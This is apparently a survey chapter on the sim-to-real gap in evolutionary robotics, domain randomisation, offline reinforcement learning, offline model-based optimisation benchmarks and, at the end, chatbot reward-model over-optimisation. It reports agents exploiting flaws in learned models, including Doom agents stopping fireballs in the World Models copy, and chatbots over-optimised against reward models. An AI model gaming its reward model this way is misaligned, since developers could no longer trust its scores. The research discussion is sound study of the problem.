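| Simulated noise | Match, obstacles | Match, lamp | Quality, obstacles | Quality, lamp |
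|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Across both tasks, the average match was 7.9 with noise at the measured level, 5.9 with no noise and 6.1 with double noise. Each average covers only ten networks, but by a standard t-test, either difference from the measured level would arise by luck less than 2% of the time. A bigger worry is that the researchers marked the matches themselves, by eye, and don't mention hiding the noise level from whoever gave the marks.

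The researchers worked out how two of the failures happened, which makes them more convincing than the averages. In a simulation without noise, one robot circled the room indefinitely by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. It was blind on one side, which did no harm as long as every turn was exact. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off its route and hit things.

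The other failure came from a double-noise search on the lamp task. The network used one sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the light reached both sensors too weakly to register. In the simulator, the exaggerated noise kept pushing both readings over the threshold, which drove the robot forwards. The real robot had too little noise for this, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The network relied on the simulator's noise to move forwards, much as Layzell's circuits relied on radio waves from nearby computers.

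Jakobi and colleagues warned that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than most robots because it has precise motors and simple sensors. They thought more complicated machines would still have to evolve in the real world, at least for a while.

### Minimal simulations

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) changed his position from two years earlier and argued that a simulator can be crude and incomplete if it prevents the search from relying on the parts that are wrong.

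His method starts with a short list of facts about the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task. The simulator models these roughly. Its other details are there only because the program needs them to run, and they change at random from one trial to the next. Each candidate's score is its average over several trials, so a design that relies on these details will do well in some trials and badly in others, and will score lower than one that ignores them. The modelled facts also vary, but only by about as much as they might be wrong, which favours designs that can tolerate the error.

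The variation has to be between trials, because a design can depend on noise that is present in every trial, as the jittering robot did.

Jakobi's first test was a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and at the junction had to turn towards the side where the light had been. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and modelled only straight corridors, not the junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second and rotated it 90 degrees. The wall now behind the robot had no counterpart in the real maze, so the program made the sensor readings from that stretch sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. It also varied the width of the corridors from 13 to 23 centimetres, the length of the first from 40 to 60 centimetres, the length of the lit section and the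 robot's starting angle.

The search took about four hours and simulated some 17 months of driving. Jakobi loaded one evolved network onto a real Khepera robot, and it turned the correct way in all 60 trials. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

The second test, at Sussex, was harder. A camera hung from a moving frame had to steer towards a white triangle and away from a white square. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for this task on the machine itself, in about 36 hours. These controllers were about 80% reliable, but they failed if someone opened the blinds and failed completely under flashing lamps. Evolution on real hardware had again produced a hidden dependence, here on the laboratory's lighting.

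Jakobi's simulator did not model the lighting. It assumed only that a camera pixel would read between 0 and 13 when pointed at a black wall, and between 14 and 15 when pointed at a white shape. The way readings behaved within those ranges changed from trial to trial, and pixels pointed at the floor or ceiling could have any value. Under the real disco lights, the evolved network reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. One of the five failures happened when Jakobi's body blocked the light while he was polishing the rails.

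These results are impressive, but the experiment lacked a comparison group evolved in the same simulator without the variation. The 60 trials tested one network and the 200 trials tested another, so they measure how reliable those two networks were and are much weaker evidence about how often the method works.

Jakobi tried to make a direct comparison with the earlier work by using the same kind of network and the same search method. Repeated runs produced nothing reliable, apparently because those networks could not cope with so much variation, so he switched to a different kind of network. He had expected such a limit. If a simulator needs more variation than the search can handle, nothing good enough to transfer evolves.

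### Finding out where the simulator is right

A few trials on the physical robot can show which designs the simulator gets wrong. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) describe a method that fits a model to such trials. The model predicts from a design's description how well the simulator will match reality for that design. They call this match the design's transferability, and the search tries to maximise it along with the simulated score.

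As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a team has tested two gaits on a legged robot. A hopping gait covers 1.2 metres in simulation and 0.4 on the floor, an error of 0.8. A shuffling gait covers 0.7 metres in simulation and 0.65 on the floor, an error of 0.05. A third gait, untested on the real robot, covers 1.0 metre in simulation. The amount its body bounces is twice as far from the hop's as from the shuffle's. If the shuffle's error therefore counts twice as much as the hop's, the predicted error for the third gait is ⅔ × 0.05 + ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.3 metres.

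The search drops a gait only if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. It keeps all three gaits here because the hop has the highest simulated score, the shuffle has the lowest error, and the third gait lies between them. Periodically, the program picks a remaining gait that differs from those already tested, runs it on the robot and adds the result to the model. At the end, the team chooses the fastest gait whose predicted error is acceptably small.

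In their main study of the method, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux found controllers that worked well on a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one, using about ten physical trials for each. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) applied the method to a six-legged robot. A few dozen short trials were enough to produce several hundred gaits that took the robot in different directions.

The method avoids the simulator's mistakes but doesn't correct them. If the simulator wrongly gives a good gait a low score, the search will probably discard it before anyone tries it on the robot. The predictions also depend on how the experimenter chose to describe the gaits. Two gaits might make the robot bounce equally but place its feet at different angles. If the simulator is wrong about only one of those angles, a model based on bouncing will still make the same prediction for both gaits.

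### Correcting the simulator

Researchers can instead use the same physical trials to correct the simulator. Bongard and Lipson, in *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change* (2004), did this for a four-legged robot with unknown damage. Their program alternated between two searches. The first evolved a controller in the current simulator and ran it once on the damaged robot, recording the sensor readings. The second evolved changes to the simulator, such as a missing leg, a weak motor or a sloping floor, until the simulated robot produced the same readings under the same controller. The first search then started again in the corrected simulator.

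After four such rounds, the robot could usually walk again. When Bongard and Lipson evolved new controllers directly on a damaged robot, they needed 3,550 trials and recovered only 80% of its original performance.

At first, the second search compared only the distance that the real and simulated robots travelled, and it could not diagnose partial faults, such as a motor at half strength. Walking is so sensitive to small differences that two robots with almost the same fault soon move quite differently, so the distance each has travelled after 1,000 time steps is nearly useless for identifying the fault. Bongard and Lipson switched to comparing sensor readings over the first 20 steps, before the movements had time to diverge. With this single change, and ten runs for each fault, the program recovered from five kinds of damage that it had previously failed to handle.

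However, the "physical" robot in this study was itself a simulation. It differed from the simulator only by the damage the researchers had added, so the program was never tested on subtler errors in the physics. The researchers also tried three faults that were not among the changes the program could make, including a body part that lost weight when the program could only add it. The average recovery was not statistically significant for any of the three.

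A later version of the method ran on a real four-legged robot. After 16 short movements, the program had worked out how the robot's parts were connected in 13 of 30 attempts, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that chose their movements at random. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer after part of a leg broke off. The program's estimate of the leg's length was then off by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for the random versions. Most of the gaits evolved in the corrected model moved the real robot forwards, though the distances did not fully match the predictions.

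Engineers still use data from real robots to correct simulators. In 2025 a team from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA trained a humanoid robot in simulation, recorded how its real movements differed from the simulated ones, and fitted a neural network to the differences. They added this network to the simulator and continued training there. The robot then followed athletic movements more closely than it did when trained with randomisation alone. The next section covers work in which the entire simulator is a learned model.

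### Domain randomisation

Researchers revived Jakobi's approach on a much larger scale once neural networks and graphics processors had improved. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude computer-generated pictures. From picture to picture, they randomly varied the colours and patterns of every surface, the lighting, the camera position and the clutter on the table. They hoped the network would handle a real photograph as one more variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot arm using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy dropped when the training pictures used fewer than about a thousand patterns. The team called the method domain randomisation, the name it still has.

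OpenAI then applied the method to physical properties. In 2018 its researchers used simulation to train a controller for a five-fingered robot hand, which had to turn a block to one requested position after another without dropping it. They varied friction, the block's weight and size, the strength of the motors, and other properties. They also trained controllers with some of the variation removed, so the experiment properly tested the effect of the variation.

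| Variation during training | Median successes in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Everything | 13 |
| Everything except sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Everything except physics | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 |

Results varied widely between trials, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 may be luck. The other two differences are hard to explain that way, and varying the physics was essential for this hand.

The following year, the hand learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A standard algorithm worked out the moves, and the neural network carried them out. This time the program set its own ranges, starting with a single fixed simulator and widening each range whenever the network did well. The best network solved a fully scrambled cube in two of ten attempts, while one trained with ranges chosen by people never got halfway.

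Results have since improved a lot for fast-moving machines. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, flown by a network trained in simulation, beat three former world champions in a race in Abu Dhabi. In December 2025 Younggyo Seo and colleagues reported training humanoid robots to walk with 15 minutes of simulation on one graphics card. Their simulator varied the physics, roughened the ground and pushed the robots at random. The resulting controllers worked on real robots.

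### The cost of too much variation

A design that has to work under many conditions usually gives up some performance under each of them. Suppose a vehicle must stop within 20 metres, and its simulator assumes that the brakes slow it by 10 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so the fastest speed that looks safe is 20 metres per second. If the simulator varies the deceleration by up to 30%, the vehicle must also stop in time when a is 7, which limits its speed to 16.7 metres per second. The table shows the results for real decelerations of 9.5 on a dry road and 6 on a wet one.

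| Variation in simulated brakes | Speed chosen (m/s) | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 21.1 m | 33.3 m |
| 10% | 19.0 | 18.9 m | 30.0 m |
| 30% | 16.7 | 14.7 m | 23.3 m |
| 50% | 14.1 | 10.5 m | 16.7 m |

If the brakes are not varied in simulation, the vehicle overshoots even on a dry road, because the simulator overestimates braking performance by 5%. Varying the brakes by 10% fixes this but makes the vehicle slightly slower. Varying them by 50% makes it almost 30% slower than the original design. This is the only setting that works on a wet road, but the loss of speed is unnecessary if the vehicle only drives on dry ones.

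In 2025, Robin Ferede and colleagues at Delft trained controllers for racing drones in simulation, varying the simulated drone's properties by 0, 10, 20 or 30%. The controllers trained without variation failed on the real drones. Among the others, more variation made the controllers more robust but slower. The team also trained a single network on a range wide enough to cover two quite different drones. It could fly both, but not as fast as networks trained for each one.

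Varying the simulator also makes the search harder. OpenAI's robot hand needed about 3 years of simulated practice to learn to turn the block in a fixed simulator, and about 100 years to reach a similar level when everything varied. A more severe form of the same problem stopped Jakobi's first networks from evolving at all.

A controller can avoid some of the lost performance if it can work out which conditions it is in. A vehicle that tests its brakes before it speeds up could drive fast on dry roads and slowly on wet ones. OpenAI controlled its robot hand with a network that had memory, so that it could adjust to the friction and weight it met during a trial. A controller can adjust only to conditions that affect its sensor readings, and a fixed body cannot adjust at all.

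### Whether bodies transfer too

Most transfer experiments evolve a controller for a robot that already exists, so researchers can measure the robot before they write the simulator. When the search also designs the body, they have no robot to measure until they build one. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved robots made of bars and motors, along with their controllers, and made three of them with a 3D printer. The distances below are corrected for the smaller size of the printed copies.

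| Robot | Distance in simulation | Distance when built |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

The robot with the lowest simulated score went furthest in reality. Lipson and Pollack attributed the shortfall in the other two to slipping limbs, which the simulator's friction model had not predicted. Three robots are too few to establish a general rule, but we would expect this order if high scores came partly from errors in the friction model. The robots had no sensors, so they could not detect the slipping and compensate.

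In 2012, Jonathan Hiller and Lipson tested soft designs, in which every part bends. They first evolved beams of hard and soft material that had to bend into particular shapes, and the printed beams matched the predictions to within 0.5 to 7.6%. They then evolved soft robots that moved by swelling and shrinking, and built one that performed within 15% of its simulated score. The robot's error was probably larger because a beam only has to bend, while a robot also has to grip the floor.

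In 2020, Sam Kriegman and colleagues built evolved bodies out of living frog cells, with skin cells as passive material and heart muscle cells as motors. They could not control exactly when each muscle cell contracted, so they first discarded any design whose simulated movement random changes in timing disrupted. The copies they built moved roughly in the predicted direction, and moved much less when turned upside down. Because the cells were the same either way up, this is good evidence that the evolved shape produced the movement.

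An antenna is much easier to transfer because it has no moving parts, it doesn't touch the ground, and engineers can calculate the radio waves from a bent wire very accurately. NASA used two evolutionary algorithms to design an antenna for the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues describe building the best design from each algorithm and measuring it alongside the contractor's hand-designed antenna, a set of four wires wound into a helix. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both evolved antennas performed better than the helix.

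Neither of those two designs suited the mission that eventually flew. *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005) explains that a change of launch vehicle put the satellites into a much lower orbit, which changed the antenna requirements. By then the original antennas were already in flight-qualification tests, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. The simulations had been accurate, but for conditions that no longer applied. The team made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to the scoring, and had a new design within about a month. The satellites launched with it on 22 March 2006.

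The antenna shows that an evolved design can go from simulation to working equipment, and the comparison with the helix makes it stronger evidence than an anecdote. But NASA built only the highest-scoring designs and tested them thoroughly before launch, so the mission doesn't show how often evolved antennas fail.

### Dependence on the experimenter's list

The comparisons of noise levels, drone settings and variations for the robot hand show that changing the simulator changes how well designs transfer, but they show this only for the properties that somebody thought to change. Jakobi's method requires the experimenter to notice every part of the simulator that has no basis in reality. He considered this the hardest step because many of those parts are accidental. A programmer who never considers that a floor could be slippery will neither model slipping nor vary it. Thompson and Layzell's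 method of evolving a circuit across several chips has a small advantage here, because real chips also differ in ways that nobody has listed.

Robots sometimes cope with conditions that their simulators did not include. Jakobi's Khepera managed the 11-centimetre corridor, and OpenAI's hand kept working, though less well, when researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand may have coped because these changes had effects similar to those of the variations it had trained with. A glove, for instance, changes the friction and feel of the fingers, and the simulator had already varied friction.

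## Experiments that optimised against learned models

A hand-written simulator contains only the physics that somebody thought to include. Researchers can avoid this limitation by fitting a model to recordings of the real system and running the search inside the fitted model. If the floor was slippery during the recordings, the model can learn this without anyone listing friction as a variable.

A hand-written law of motion may still hold at speeds that nobody tested, but a fitted model is reliable only near its data, and the optimiser can search outside that region.

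### An agent trained inside a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a scenario in the video game Doom without letting it practise in the game. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, whose score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). They recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next picture's 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current picture, the player's move and a memory of earlier steps. Its predictions served as a playable copy of the game. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 weights of a simple controller so that the player survived as long as possible in this copy.

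In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Such tricks were easier to find because the controller could read the learned model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing inside a game engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

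The copy assigns probabilities to possible next pictures and draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. An average above 750 counts as solving the task, and the ± figures give the spread between games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
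|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

A made-up example shows why randomness helped. At temperature τ, the program raises each alternative's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 1% chance of shooting at each step when the temperature is 1, a full-length game contains about 21 fireballs. At 1.15, there are about 38. At 0.5, the chance falls to about one in 9,800, or about one fireball every five games, and at 0.1 there are practically none.

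Ha and Schmidhuber observed that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have survived there, so the search did not favour controllers that could dodge. Higher temperatures made the monsters dangerous again. They also made the learned model's response to each move less predictable, which spoiled tricks that relied on an exact response. Too much randomness made the learned model so difficult that the agent learned less, as also happened with too much variation in Jakobi's robot simulations.

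The scores in the learned game were misleading for choosing the temperature, because the two highest came from the agents that did worst in the real game. Those agents scored slightly below random play there, though the small difference could be due to chance. The researchers had to test the agents in the real game to find the best temperature.

Random play was enough to build a useful copy of this simple game, but it would rarely reach the later stages of a harder one. For such games, Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeatedly training an agent in the copy, letting it play the real game, and refitting the copy to the new recordings, which cover the places the agent has learned to visit.

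### Extrapolation error in learning from fixed data

Collecting new data can be too expensive or dangerous, for instance when the agent controls a vehicle. Researchers then try to train it from existing records. Many such methods fit a network Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. For each recorded action, which earned reward r and led to situation s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

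r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every possible action a′, including those that nobody has tried in s′.

Suppose a robot's records contain only one action in situation B, a short step that earned 1 point and ended the run. A leap from B would make the robot fall and earn nothing, but the network happens to estimate its value at 20. The records also contain a step from A to B that earned 1 point. With γ at 0.9, the correct value of that step is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, but the update uses the estimate for the leap and gives 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. A 1-point step leading to A then gets 1 + 0.9 × 19 = 18.1, when its correct value is 2.71. The network overrates these recorded actions because they lead towards an action that isn't in the data. The error shrinks by only a tenth with each step back.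 With γ at 0.99, a common choice, over a third of it remains after a hundred steps.

The updates can also increase the original error. All of a network's estimates depend on the same weights, so raising the value of the step from A may also raise the value of the leap. If the leap's value always ends up 20% above the step's, each round of updates changes it from L to 1.2 × (1 + 0.9L), or 1.2 + 1.08L. Starting from 20, it passes 1,600 after fifty rounds.

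An agent that could act would soon try the leap, fall over and record the low reward. Its overestimates can be useful, because they encourage exploration. An agent trained only on fixed data can't test its overestimates, so they go uncorrected. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They attribute it to actions missing from the data, small samples of chance outcomes, and training that concentrates on whatever is common in the data.

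Researchers tested a standard algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with three sets of records. The first contained a million varied steps from an agent's whole training. The second came from an agent that was still learning, while another agent learned from the same records at the same time without acting. The third contained a million steps by a trained expert. In each case, the agent that learned without acting did much worse than the agent that had produced the records.

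The test with shared records is the most informative, because the two agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the passive agent did worse in every trial. The active agent's data covered the actions it was likely to take, while the passive agent's mistakes led it to select actions that the records did not cover. The expert's records didn't help either, because they contained few examples of bad actions. The passive agent soon rated untried actions above the expert's, and its value estimates diverged.

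As a remedy, Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the agent to actions like those in the data. A generative model, trained to imitate the recorded actions, proposes n candidates. A second network may adjust each by at most Φ, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the agent copies the data, and as both grow the method turns back into the ordinary algorithm. Two networks also estimate each value separately, and the update uses

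λ × (the lower estimate) + (1 − λ) × (the higher estimate).

If the two estimates are 4 and 12 and λ is 0.75, the result is 6, below their average of 8, so actions that lead to unfamiliar situations tend to lose value.

In every task, this method matched or beat the agent that had collected the data. Simple copying did better on the expert's records, as expected. The researchers proved that, for problems with finitely many situations and no chance outcomes, an exact version of the method finds the best behaviour that uses only recorded actions. If the best action is a leap and nobody recorded one, the method will never find it.

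*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same problem in Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the single player that had produced the data, which had little variety. The best performers had stable value estimates. In 2020, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues trained algorithms on everything an agent had experienced while learning each Atari game, and some algorithms with no special protection outperformed that agent. Varied data can therefore solve much of the problem, although the varied Hopper records were not enough for the algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues tested.

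### Offline optimisation and its remedies

Offline optimisation applies the same restriction to designs. An engineer has a list of past designs with their measured scores, and must propose better designs without new measurements. The obvious approach is to fit a surrogate model f(x), which predicts the score of design x, and search for the x with the highest predicted score. When this fails, the usual explanation is that the surrogate overestimates some designs far from the data, and the search finds them. Researchers have developed four main remedies.

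Brandon Trabucco and colleagues introduced conservative objective models in 2021. During training, a short search repeatedly looks for designs that the current surrogate rates highly. The surrogate then learns to minimise

(mean squared error on the data) + α × (average f at the designs found − average f at the recorded designs).

This penalty lowers predictions where the search tends to go. It works only if the surrogate can curve. In the aerofoil example, if the engineer fits a straight line to the readings from 0 to 10 degrees and applies the penalty at 40 degrees, the slope becomes 0.11 − 1.75α. If α is below about 0.063, the line still rises and the search still returns 40 degrees. If α is larger, the line falls and the search returns 0 degrees, where this wing has no lift. A flexible curve could rise through the readings and fall beyond them, but α would still determine how far beyond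 them the search goes.

Another remedy is to fit several surrogates, from different random starting points or samples of the data, and to maximise

(average prediction) − κ × (standard deviation of the predictions).

Disagreement between the surrogates reveals only the errors they do not share, so it may be smaller than hoped where data are missing. Straight lines fitted to different samples of the aerofoil readings would have almost the same slope. With typical errors of 0.01, their predictions at 40 degrees would differ by only about 0.03, while the actual error there is about 3.3. κ would have to be about a hundred to cancel that error.

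A simpler method is to maximise f(x) − λ × (distance from x to the nearest data). With λ above 0.11 per degree, the aerofoil search stops at 10 degrees, so it has the same drawback as a fixed limit of 10 degrees. The engineer also has to choose a measure of distance, which is harder for a molecule than for an angle.

Finally, a generative model can produce designs resembling the good ones. By Bayes' rule,

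p(x given a high score) is proportional to p(high score given x) × p(x),

where p(x) measures how typical x is of the known designs. Suppose a strange design has a predicted 90% chance of a high score and a p(x) of 0.001, and a familiar one has a 20% chance and a p(x) of 0.1. The model will produce the familiar design about 22 times as often. This protects the search as long as the estimate of p(x) is itself reliable for strange designs.

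Such methods need examples of good designs, which the data often lack. *ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) creates artificial ones. It fits several Gaussian processes to the data with different settings and treats each one's average prediction as an invented objective. It then takes low-scoring and high-scoring designs for each objective and trains a network to turn the low-scoring ones into the high-scoring ones. Applying this network to the best recorded designs gives the candidates.

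Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) also use invented objectives in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, but they train the surrogate to match the objectives' slopes. They consider it unnecessary to match the scores because adding a constant to every score would not change which design is best. They acknowledge that the method assumes the real objective is at least approximately smooth where its scores are high. Invented objectives can provide more examples of what that assumption implies, but no new measurements.

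### Benchmark results and their weaknesses

Researchers usually compare these methods on Design-Bench, a set of tasks that Trabucco and colleagues released in 2022. It hides the better designs from the method and then scores the designs the method proposes. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five of the tasks. Two involve the body shapes of simulated robots, one a superconducting material, and two the binding of short DNA sequences to a protein. The table shows three of the strongest methods. A score of 1 means that the proposed design is as good as the best one in the full data set, including the hidden part.

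| Task | Best design in the visible data | *ROOT* | Ranking method of 2025 | Lyu and colleagues' ranking method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.958 | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.967 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.451 | 0.514 | 0.506 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.686 |

All three methods improved on the visible data in every task, so learning from poor designs can lead to much better ones. This is clearest in the 8-letter DNA task, where each letter may contribute partly independently to binding. If so, a method can learn from mediocre sequences which letters help, then combine them.

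However, each figure is the true score of the best of 128 proposals. A method that proposed one excellent design and 127 useless ones would get a top score, but an engineer would have to build up to 128 designs to find the excellent one. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether the surrogate's top-ranked design works, which matters more when each test is expensive.

The differences between the leading methods are also small. The two ranking methods differ by less than the larger of their standard deviations on every task, yet their average ranks of 1.6 and 2.6 make one look clearly better. The settings Lyu and colleagues used for their method also ranked best in their own comparisons of true scores, which an engineer with only fixed data could not use to choose settings.

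Some of Design-Bench's scoring is unreliable. The scores for the DNA tasks come from measurements of the possible sequences, but the "true" score for the superconductor task comes from a random forest fitted to measured materials, so a high score means that one fitted model agrees with another. If the surrogate and the forest make the same mistake because they learned from overlapping data, the benchmark will count that mistake as a success. Later users dropped another task, controlling the Hopper robot, because the evaluator's scores did not match those in the benchmark's own data.

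### Ranking designs or predicting their scores

Lyu and colleagues argue that a surrogate used for search needs to rank the best designs above the others, whereas most work on offline optimisation has concentrated on predicting every score accurately. Ma and Zhao's examples had already shown that a search can choose bad designs even when its model is very accurate. Lyu and colleagues try to prove that training a surrogate to rank designs gives better guarantees than training it to predict their scores.

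They call a design near-optimal if its true value is within ε of the best. The ranking error E is the probability that the surrogate rates a randomly chosen near-optimal design no higher than a randomly chosen worse one. For a surrogate trained on pairs of designs to put the better one first, they prove that, with high probability,

E ≤ (ranking error on the training pairs) + C + M.

C allows for the flexibility of the surrogate and the limited amount of data. M is the mismatch, which measures how much the training pairs differ from pairs of near-optimal and worse designs. For a surrogate trained to predict scores, the bound is

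E ≤ (8/γ²) × (mean squared error on the data + C′),

where C′ plays the same role as C, and γ is the smallest difference in true value between a near-optimal design and a worse one. If γ is 0.1, the multiplier is 800. A mean squared error of just 0.00125 then allows E to be 1, which tells the engineer nothing.

Three problems weaken the comparison. The bound for predicting scores has no mismatch term because its proof assumes that half the data came from the near-optimal designs. This leaves out the main difficulty of offline optimisation, which the other bound includes. If the objective varies smoothly, γ is also practically zero, since designs just inside and just outside the near-optimal set are almost equally good. Finally, both results are upper limits on the error, so a looser limit for one method does not prove that it performs worse.

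Lyu and colleagues then show that M is at most a constant times a distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the training designs to match the target ones. They identify the distance between the data and the near-optimal designs as the main source of error. Their method tries to reduce it by treating the top 20% of the recorded designs as near-optimal and training the surrogate mainly to rank these above the rest. This makes better use of the good designs in the data, but the best recorded designs may still be far from the best possible ones.

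An experiment on the Branin function supports their argument about distance. Branin is a standard test problem with two variables and three equally good peaks. They trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs. All the surrogates made more ranking errors as the test designs moved further from the training data, but their own made the fewest. It also recovered all three peaks, while a surrogate trained to predict scores missed one. Branin is smooth, so a model can infer much about its peaks from the surrounding slopes.

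The usual diagnosis therefore still holds, with a modification. Errors far from the data, in scores or rankings, remain the main danger, but a surrogate does not need to predict scores accurately everywhere.

### When the data lack good designs

Lyu and colleagues conclude that no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation when the best designs are far from the data. Their theorem does not prove this, because it only sets an upper limit on the error. The limit also includes a term equal to the full width of the data set, so it stays high even when the best designs are in the data.

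*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews stronger evidence, in the form of theorems by Eric Balkanski, Yaron Singer and colleagues. They show that for some problems, no method can reliably find a good design from a reasonable number of samples alone, whatever distribution the samples come from. This is true even though a model can learn to predict nearly all scores well from a reasonable number of samples, and an engineer who could choose which designs to test would quickly find the best one. For one family of bowl-shaped functions with values from 0 to 1, no method can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum.

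A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a design consists of 100 switches, 20 of which are blockers. If any blocker is on, the score is 0.5. Otherwise, the score is 0.5 plus 1/160 for each of the other 80 switches that is on, so the best design scores 1. A random design has all 20 blockers off about once in a million times, so ten thousand random designs will almost certainly all score 0.5. A model that always predicts 0.5 will be almost perfectly accurate on new random designs, but the data contain no information about which switches are blockers.

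An engineer who could test designs would need only about a hundred tests. They would start with every switch off, turn on one at a time, and leave it on only if the score rose. Data from designs with a single switch on would also solve this example, but the theorems cover problems in which no choice of sampling distribution helps.

Conservative penalties, ensembles and ranking might prevent a predicted score of 0.9 for a design that would get 0.5, which is useful, but here they cannot supply the information needed to identify the design that scores 1. Additional knowledge can supply it. For example, Qian and colleagues describe a result by Chen and colleagues on choosing sets that together cover as many items as possible. Under certain conditions, a method can find a good choice if the data list which items each set covers, not just how many.

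Qian and colleagues also prove that a surrogate need only be accurate for the designs that the search evaluates. One of their results covers a search that builds a set of k items by repeatedly adding the item that looks best, where each addition is worth less as the set grows. With exact scores and k = 10, the search is guaranteed to achieve at least 65% of the best possible value. If the surrogate is within 1% of the truth for every set that the search considers, the guarantee falls to 59%, and with errors of up to 5% it falls to 42%. These are worst cases, and typical results would be better.

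The surrogate's errors help determine which designs the search reaches. An engineer cannot confirm that the surrogate is accurate for those designs without true evaluations of them, which offline optimisation rules out. Qian and colleagues say that their theory motivates their practical method but does not guarantee it. The method learns from artificial paths of improving designs assembled from the data, and it ranked 3.1 on average among 25 methods on Design-Bench.

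### Over-optimised reward models

Chatbot developers met the same problem on a large scale. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this optimisation continues. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices and optimised against those.

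One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the chatbot from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n. They found that the true score changed by approximately

d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The true score rises until d = a/(2b), then falls, and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If it peaked at n = 100, it would take about five million answers to lose the whole gain, assuming the formula held that far. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d × (a − b × ln d). Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. Penalising the KL divergence acted much like stopping early, and did not give a better true score at the same distance.

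Researchers then tried remedies similar to those in offline optimisation. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues found that combining several reward models greatly reduced over-optimisation in a similar set-up. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that this helped but did not eliminate over-optimisation, because the combined models often shared the same errors, as the straight lines fitted to the aerofoil data did.

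In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that picking the answer a reward model scores highest out of n can give worse results as n grows, and designed a more cautious selection rule that avoids this. Noam Razin and colleagues showed in the same year that if a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, a chatbot trained on it by reinforcement learning learns very slowly. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can train the chatbot better.

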